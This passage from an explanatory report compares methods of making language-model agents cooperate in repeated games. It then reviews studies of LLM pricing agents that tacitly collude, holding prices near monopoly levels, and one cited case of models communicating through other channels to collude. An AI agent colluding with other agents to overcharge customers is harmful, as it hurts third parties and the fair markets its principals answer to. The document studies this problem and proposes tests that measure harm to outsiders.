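The method also takes a lot of compute and is somewhat unreliable. Each Trust-and-Split run took about 48 hours on a high-end GPU, or 384 hours for all eight runs. Olmo-3-7B, trained with the settings for Qwen, failed in all three attempts and began to produce malformed text. Training also requires both players' rewards, though the finished agent doesn't need them. These rewards are available in a simulation but rarely from a real competitor.

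Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each game, with different values of β, and don't report how an agent trained on one game plays another. The agents could have learned reciprocity in general or only how to reciprocate in the game they were trained on.

### Choosing a method

No experiment compares prompts, vectors, copied reasoning and reward training on the same model and games, so the table below summarises results from separate experiments and does not rank the methods.

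| Method | Control | Persistence | Exploitability | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Easy to edit, but sensitive to layout | Present only while the text is in the prompt; cooperation can still decay in long games | Depends on the instruction and the game | The prompt |
| Steering vector | Adjustable strength, with possible side effects | The builder must add it at every run; not tested in games of hundreds of rounds | An agreeableness vector raised cooperation with a constant defector from 0.00 to 0.44 | The model's activations |
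| Copied reasoning | Set by the examples, whose moves may matter as much as their style | In the weights; lasted 500 rounds between copies, except in some traveler's dilemma runs | Not tested | Example texts, and the weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Reward training | Set by the reward, but the agent may learn a move instead of the goal | In the weights until further training; tested in games of 5 to 10 rounds | High with the utilitarian reward, low in most Advantage Alignment runs | The weights, a simulated game and a score for each move |

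Training a model to copy reasoning doesn't always require access to its weights. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. It calculated the choices in its training examples from formulas for a self-interested and a morally motivated player, so it didn't need to collect reasoning from other models. But a builder who uses such a service depends on the provider to keep the tuned model available.

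Prompting is the sensible first step. Piche and colleagues found that a Qwen model without extra training played roughly tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma when told to. Prompting didn't produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games, even though the instructions explained what cooperating and defecting meant there. For those games, training seems worthwhile.

A vector is more useful when the builder needs to adjust the strength of a trait or switch it off quickly, and has already checked how the agent treats a defector. If the agent will face opponents that can learn, Advantage Alignment has the best evidence so far, though the builder will probably have to train several agents and discard some.

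Copied reasoning could become an alternative that takes fewer resources if the examples included games with defectors. Far-sighted reasoning would then sometimes end in retaliation and sometimes in a return to cooperation, and the model would have to learn when each makes sense. The builder should select these examples partly by the move they end in, because selecting by style alone produced a set in which almost every text ended in cooperation.

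## When agents cooperate at other people's expense

The measures of cooperation so far have counted only the players' payoffs, so they can miss harm to other people. Two competing shops, for example, are in a social dilemma because each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do it. If they cooperate, prices stay high and their customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers do this without communicating or agreeing on anything.

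### Two sellers and a hundred customers

Most of the experiments below use a simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 to study an older kind of pricing algorithm. Each unit costs its seller $1. With two sellers charging p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from the first is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where the 1 stands for buying nothing. At $1.47 each, neither seller can gain in a single round by changing its own price. This is the competitive price. At $1.92 each, their joint profit is highest, so a monopolist who owned both firms would charge that.

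The customers' gain is how much better off they are than if neither product existed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a standard formula for this. Here, the gain per customer is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator above. These are the results in dollars per round for 100 potential customers.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
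| Both charge $1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 71.8 |
| Both charge $1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 33.1 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 | 45.9 |

When both prices rise from $1.47 to $1.92, the sellers gain about $23 between them and the customers lose about $39.

If B charges $1.92, A's most profitable price is $1.66, which earns it an extra $7.30 in that round. But if B then charges $1.47 forever, A earns $11.50 less in every later round. The earlier grim-trigger formula implies that a selfish seller should keep the price high if its discount factor is above about 0.4.

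Caring about the other player doesn't help the customers either. An agent that values its rival's profit more than about half as much as its own would rather stay at $1.92 than undercut to $1.66, even in a single round. The utilitarian reward from the previous section, which adds both players' points together, is highest when both charge the monopoly price.

### What the instructions said

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in this market for 300 rounds. Each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with the notes it wrote in the previous round. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

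The experiment compared two instructions, and both told the agent that its top priority was to "maximize the user's profit in the long run." They then differed:

- The profit instruction told the agent to explore many strategies but to avoid actions that undermine profitability.
- The undercutting instruction told it to explore risky or aggressive options as well, and reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

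Fish and colleagues say the profit instruction repeats the long-run goal, but the added text mentions only profit. The two instructions therefore set the same time horizon, so comparing them doesn't test patience. Neither instruction mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. The sample prompts in the appendix contain another sentence, found in neither published instruction, that tells the agent to watch the competitor's prices and respond profitably. If the main runs included it, some of the agents' responsiveness came from the prompt.

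Each instruction was tested in 21 runs. Over the last 50 rounds, agents given the undercutting instruction charged $1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Agents given the profit instruction charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their profits came close to the monopoly level.

In February 2026, the same team gave GPT-5.2 agents the same profit instruction. The agents still overcharged, with an average price of $1.79, and earned a little under half of the extra profit available from collusion.

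### Did fear of a price war keep prices high?

Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' notes mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of the games, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose a price again.

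The new prices were 3.9 cents higher on average than the original ones. The same procedure with sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents, so the content of the sentences mattered, not just the erasing of the notes. The effect is under a tenth of the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it covers only one decision, and small increases could build up as the agents respond to each other.

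The evidence of actual retaliation is weaker. After round 100, when a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the profit instruction charged about one cent less in the next round, and an agent with the undercutting instruction charged about 0.2 cents less.

At the stronger rate, a seller that undercut once from $1.92 to $1.66 and then returned to $1.92 would gain $7.30 immediately and lose only about $2.60 in later rounds. Retaliation that mild shouldn't deter a selfish seller. Either the agents retaliate more strongly against large cuts than this average suggests, or they overestimate the retaliation they would face. Testing them against a scripted competitor that makes one large cut would show which explanation is right.

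### Making the sellers less patient

Fish and colleagues also tried an instruction saying that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Prices hardly changed, averaging $1.685 compared with $1.689 under the undercutting instruction. This doesn't show that patience is irrelevant, because a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers its profit sooner and still has strong reason to keep prices high.

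Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a sharper test by putting a discount factor in the prompt, either 0.95, which is above the 0.4 threshold, or 0, which is below it. They ran each pairing ten times with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and five times with GPT-5-mini. The table shows average prices.

| Pair | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
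| Both patient | $1.80 | $2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | $2.00 |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | $1.05 |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | $2.09 |
| Both patient, told to avoid collusion | Not tested | $1.04 |

The DeepSeek results follow the theory closely. They are also some of the most direct evidence that an instruction about patience can change repeated play, and here more patience was worse for customers. Part of the price increase with the mixed pair could occur without fear of retaliation. In one run, the patient agent charged about $1.65, and against that price even a completely short-sighted seller earns the most by charging about $1.55.

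The data-access result also makes sense, because a seller that can't see its rival's prices will often miss an undercut, so the rival is less likely to face retaliation. In the worked example, if B notices only one undercut in five, A needs a discount factor of about 0.76 to keep its price high.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ. That conclusion is harder to accept for GPT-5-mini, whose mixed pairs still charged more than the monopoly price of $1.92. Its short-sighted pairs charged barely more than cost, well below the $1.47 that a selfish seller would have charged.

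Steering vectors can also move prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) built one from the agents' largest moves toward collusion and toward competition. Adding it at a strength of 50 produced the study's strongest collusion, and a strength of −50 brought prices very close to the competitive level. Steering had no statistically significant effect on how collusive a 7-billion-parameter judge rated the agents' written reasoning. A stronger judge might have noticed a difference, but as with forgiveness, an agent's moves are a safer guide than its explanations. Because this vector was built from pricing behaviour, the results don't show how a patience vector would affect prices.

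### More sellers and different models

Collusion should become harder as the number of sellers grows. Keppo and colleagues report that patient DeepSeek agents charged 36% above the competitive price with three sellers, 11% with four and only 3% with five. But the researchers calculated all three percentages from $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price is lower with more sellers, at about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five.

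Relative to those prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Four sellers therefore overcharged by about the same percentage as two, although their prices rose less of the way toward the monopoly price. Five sellers did not settle on a common price within 1,000 rounds, but their customers still paid well above the competitive level.

Mixing LLM agents with other software lowered prices more. When a DeepSeek agent faced a Q-learning program, which learns the value of each price by trial and error, prices ended 2 to 8% above the competitive level. These figures may be slightly low because, for pairs that never settled, the study reports the lower of the two final prices.

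Lee tested mixtures of language models in a market with four sellers, using inexpensive models from four companies and 20 runs per combination. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit, four Claude agents reached 79%, four Gemini agents 72%, four DeepSeek agents 24% and four GPT agents −15%. Two Claude and two Gemini agents together reached 92%, more than four agents of either model.

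The mixed markets averaged 31%, compared with 40% for the unmixed markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A market with one agent of each kind reached only 2%, but that drop is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. A regulator therefore can't assume that competition is safe just because sellers buy their models from different companies.

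The agent that keeps prices up doesn't necessarily benefit most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to hold the highest price but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the one told to undercut charged less and earned more. An owner might therefore switch to the undercutting instruction, but when both agents had it, they still overcharged.

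### Objections

These markets are very simple. The set of sellers is fixed, costs never change, and customers don't search or remember. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found high prices with random changes in demand and with products of unequal quality. They found something similar in auctions, where two bidders who both valued an item at v made an average profit of 0.115v at the auctioneer's expense when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.006v when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

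*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that agents could also keep prices high when the products were identical and the cheapest seller won every customer, though this depended on how the agents were deployed and which competitors they faced. Simpler markets may understate the problem because the agents in them can't talk to each other. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used other channels of communication to collude.

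Some evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns pricing software in general. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted such software, but not when only one did.

Another objection is that we may learn little about the models from results this sensitive to wording. For example, an instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost. But a seller has little reason to use an instruction that cuts its profit from about $22 a round under ordinary competition to about $2. Such instructions also may not work reliably. Lee reports that in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, where sellers chose quantities instead of prices, a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

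Enforcement also has to cost the sellers enough to deter them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that damages grow with the overcharge, whereas a fixed fine doesn't. In the worked example, if the sellers had to repay the customers' whole loss, high prices would stop being profitable once the chance of paying exceeded about 60%.

Finally, high prices don't prove that agents are colluding. The agents may have failed to find the most profitable price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* avoids the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Customers pay the same either way, but whether agents are colluding matters in court and when deciding how to fix them.

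### Counting the people who make no move

If a test records only the sellers' profits, very high prices can look like competition. In 14 of Lee's 20 runs with four GPT agents, prices drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20, well above the four-seller monopoly price of $2.05. If all four charge $3, each earns about $3.40 per 100 potential customers, less than half the competitive profit, because most customers buy nothing. The customers' gain falls from about $102 to less than $2.

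Mechanisms that help agents cooperate need the same scrutiny. A contract that fines defectors, or a mediator that moves for both players, could enforce a cartel as effectively as it protects a fishery.

A builder can add three things to the earlier test protocol:

1. **List everyone whose payoff depends on the moves.** Include customers, auctioneers, taxpayers, and anyone who later uses the same resource. The people affected may have agents of their own. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.
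2. **Record each group's payoff separately.** Compare it with what the group would get if the players acted selfishly in a single round, recalculating that baseline whenever the number of players changes. A single total can hide a large loss to one group behind a gain to another.
3. **Run the game in two versions with the same payoffs for the players.** In one, the gains from cooperating come out of customers' pockets. In the other, they come from avoiding waste, and nobody outside the game loses. State the effect on outsiders in both prompts. If the agent cooperates equally in both, it is giving the outsiders no weight.

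If a prompt or vector raises cooperation in both versions, the builder should keep it out of any agent that sets prices or bids against competitors, even if it works well for managing a shared resource.
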